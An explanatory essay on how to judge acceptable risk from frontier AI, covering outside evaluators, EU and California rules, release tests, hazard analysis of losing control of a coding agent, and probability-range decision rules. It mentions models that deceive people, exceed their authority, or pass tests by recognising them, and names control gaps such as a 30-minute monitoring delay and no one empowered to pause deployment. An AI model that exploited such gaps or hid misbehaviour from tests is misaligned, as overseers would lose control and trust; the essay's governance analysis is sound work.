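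Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. That access would help with the limited evidence behind the August review, but not with the lack of authority.

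Independent checks may be rare in alignment research generally. A pilot study in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten papers. Nine discussed their limitations, but none cited an independent replication, outside audit or outside red-team test of its main claim. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that researchers admit uncertainty more often than they have someone else check their results.

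### What the EU and California require

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary way for developers of the most capable models to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, including loss of control. They may give these estimates in words. The Code's examples include a risk score of "moderate" and a matrix entry that combines an "unlikely" probability with a "high" impact.

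Signatories must also explain how they decide whether a risk is acceptable. They normally do this by defining measurable tiers of model capability, and they can add other measures such as risk estimates. They must allow a safety margin and may go ahead with a model only if they judge the risks acceptable. The Code thus requires companies to estimate probability and decide whether the risk is acceptable, but they can do both without a numerical probability. It also lets each company choose the acceptable level of risk.

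California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include a model evading the control of its developer or user. Large developers must publish a framework that describes their capability thresholds and how they manage such risks. The law gives numbers for severity, but it does not specify how probable a risk must be to count as material, and it sets no maximum probability.

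A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that the law is unclear about what counts as a violation. The threat of a fine gives developers a reason to keep their commitments vague, because a company that promised to keep the risk below one in 10,000 a year would be easier to accuse of breaking its promise than one that promised to keep the risk "acceptable".

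### Stopping at a test result

A developer can hold a model back without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. If tests before release show that the model deceives people and exceeds its authority more often than the developer's standards allow, the developer can hold it back for that reason alone.

Test standards are more reliable for stopping a release than for approving one, because a failure shows that the model can misbehave, but a model may pass only because it recognised the test.

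A test standard also implies some tolerance for catastrophe, but the standard alone doesn't show how much. Suppose a company releases a model only if it exceeds its authority in less than 1% of tests, and the model then carries out ten billion tasks a year. If the test rate carries over to real use, the standard allows up to 100 million overreaches a year. If one overreach in 100 million leads to a catastrophe, the company has accepted about one catastrophe a year. If only one in ten trillion does, it has accepted a yearly risk of about one in 100,000. Determining which risk the company is taking requires an estimate of how often overreaches lead to catastrophe.

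Capability thresholds work similarly. A developer decides in advance that a model with a certain ability needs stronger safeguards. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold for automated research. These findings are compatible, because an early warning should come before the risk is high. Someone has to decide how early, based on how much risk is acceptable when the warning comes.

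Thresholds are useful mainly because outsiders can sometimes check them. OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement was unusually specific: progress equivalent to a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Most companies used vaguer phrases such as "meaningful uplift", and none set a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them.

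### Reducing risk as far as practicable

British safety law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Since a 1949 court case about a coal mine, this has meant that they can refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. An AI developer could apply this rule to each available safeguard without first estimating the total risk from its model.

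But judging the benefit takes an estimate of how much the safeguard lowers the probability of catastrophe. Suppose that a safeguard costs $1 billion, that each life is worth $10 million, and that "grossly disproportionate" means ten times the benefit. The developer may refuse the safeguard only if

$1 billion > 10 × reduction in probability × deaths × $10 million.

For a catastrophe that would kill a million people, this means the safeguard is too expensive only if it reduces the probability by less than one in 100,000. For human extinction, with eight billion deaths, the threshold is about one in 800 million. A developer that rejects such a safeguard as too expensive is therefore claiming to know that its effect is extremely small, and it would struggle to support that claim with evidence. Writing out the calculation would expose this, but it would also invite an argument about the price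 of a life and whether anyone can estimate a change of one in 800 million, which might delay the decision about the safeguard.

A second weakness of the rule is that a company could adopt every practicable safeguard and still leave a 5% chance of catastrophe, because nobody yet knows how to reduce it further. Britain's Health and Safety Executive deals with this by adding numerical limits. It generally regards a yearly risk of death above one in 1,000 for a worker, or one in 10,000 for a member of the public, as intolerable whatever the cost of reducing it, and treats risks below about one in a million as broadly acceptable. Regulators can compare many workplaces with these limits because they have accident statistics, but for misalignment they would have to rely on the same uncertain estimates that the rule was supposed to avoid.

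### Hazard analysis without probabilities

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, decided against estimating a probability. They found no established way to divide loss of control into measurable steps, no past catastrophes, and tests of models' motives that were too immature to supply inputs. Instead, they looked for ways a generic company, reconstructed from public documents, could lose control of an AI coding agent working on the company's own software. They define loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

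One of their three methods is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers developed for accidents in which no single part breaks. The analyst works through these steps:

1. List the losses to prevent, such as losing control of the company's code.
2. List the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to a loss in bad conditions. One hazard is that the safeguards don't match the model's actual capabilities.
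3. Map who controls what, which commands they can give and what feedback they receive.
4. Consider how each command could be unsafe, for example because nobody gives it, it is the wrong command, or it comes too late.
5. Trace what could cause each unsafe command.

Monitoring in the scenario has a delay of 30 minutes, so an agent that acts every ten seconds would take 180 actions before anyone saw the first. Even if the monitor then raised a correct alarm and a manager correctly ordered a stop, the damage might already be done. A fault tree built from component failures could miss this, because every component worked as designed.

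A second method treats the companies' published policies as if they were early design documents, and looks for missing controls. It revealed about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. For example, the documents described someone who could expand the AI's deployment, but nobody with the authority to reduce it or to pause or restrict the AI's use. Carlucci and colleagues stress that such people may exist inside real companies. The third method examines how ordinary variation in people's work can gradually weaken safeguards.

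These findings are useful even if nobody knows the probability of a catastrophe. A company can appoint someone to pause a deployment, or shorten a 30-minute delay, without estimating how many lives the change will save. But the analysis can't determine when a company has fixed enough gaps. A company that fixes 40 of the 50 gaps and then deploys its agent has judged the risk from the other ten to be tolerable. Two companies might also find different gaps, since the methods depend on judgement and different analysts would plausibly list different hazards.

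A company could attach a rough probability to each remaining gap, which would let outsiders question its priorities. But managers might then focus on the hazards with the highest estimates, even though these would be guesses, and neglect the hazards that nobody knew how to estimate.

### Deciding with a range of probabilities

An assessor who can't defend one probability may be able to defend a range. The usual starting point is a break-even probability. If deploying a model brings a benefit B and a catastrophe would cause a loss L, deployment is worthwhile on average only when

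p < B/L.

Suppose a government considers the loss from a catastrophe 10,000 times as large as the benefit of a year's deployment. The break-even probability is then one in 10,000 a year. The government can allow deployment if the whole range of probability estimates is below that, and refuse if the whole range is above it. In either case, it doesn't need to know where in the range the true value lies.

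When the range includes the break-even point, the decision depends on the rule for using the range. The table applies four rules to a range from one in a million to one in 1,000.

| Rule | Probability it uses | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the highest value | 1 in 1,000 | Refuse |
| Take the arithmetic mean of the two ends | 1 in 2,000 | Refuse |
| Take the geometric mean of the two ends | 1 in 32,000 | Allow |
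| Assume the lowest value | 1 in a million | Allow |

The government could also take a weighted average of the two ends of the range. It would then allow deployment only if it weighted the high end at less than about 10%. Choosing a rule is therefore partly a choice about how much risk to accept.

The government may do better to look for an option that is acceptable across the whole range. If limiting the model's permissions halved the benefit but made a catastrophe a hundred times less likely, the break-even probability would fall to one in 20,000 and the highest risk in the range would fall to one in 100,000, so the government could allow the restricted version under all four rules.

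This is the most open about acceptable risk of the alternatives described here, because B/L is a tolerance that anyone can dispute. But the result is only as good as the ends of the range, and a developer that wants approval has an incentive to lower the top end. If the developer is only 95% confident in a safety argument, the worst-case bound derived by Bishop and colleagues puts the top end at about 5%, which would mean refusal for almost any model. Choosing a lower top end requires a judgement about how bad things would be if the argument were wrong.

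### Whether to write the number down

Stelling and colleagues give two reasons for stating a risk tolerance explicitly. A company that doesn't state one still sets an acceptable level of risk when it chooses its safeguards, but outsiders cannot easily examine that level. An explicit tolerance also makes it obvious when a company weakens its standards. Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low" would be easier to interpret if the company had said beforehand what probability each term stood for and what probability would stop a release.

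Navaie proposes that safety claims should require stronger evidence as the possible harm becomes more severe and harder to reverse. He thinks a specific probability is the wrong target for alignment, which lacks the base rates and stable systems that such a target needs, so he uses the aviation figure of 10⁻⁹ only as an analogy. The principle is sensible, but it doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. Two reviewers could both follow it and disagree about a release because one would accept a risk a thousand times higher than the other, and they might not notice that this was why.

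Navaie's objection is stronger against claiming that a model meets a numerical risk limit than against setting the limit. A government can decide how much risk to accept without knowing whether any model meets that limit. But if no developer can show that its models meet it, a regulator would have to either block every powerful model or accept weak estimates, which developers could adjust until their models passed.

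In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) regard risk thresholds as better grounded in principle than capability thresholds, but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommend that companies first state how much risk would be too much, use that figure to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding about a particular model. For example, a company might choose a risk limit of one in 10,000 a year, estimate which capabilities would bring the risk near that limit, and require stronger safeguards well before a model acquires them.

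Koessler and colleagues' proposal would not make the estimate any more accurate, and a company that badly misjudged how abilities lead to harm would still set its thresholds in the wrong place. But critics could say whether they objected to the limit or to the estimate. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate bodies to set the limit, since most people exposed to the risk have no say in what a company finds acceptable. They would give the limits a more direct role in decisions if risk estimates became more reliable.
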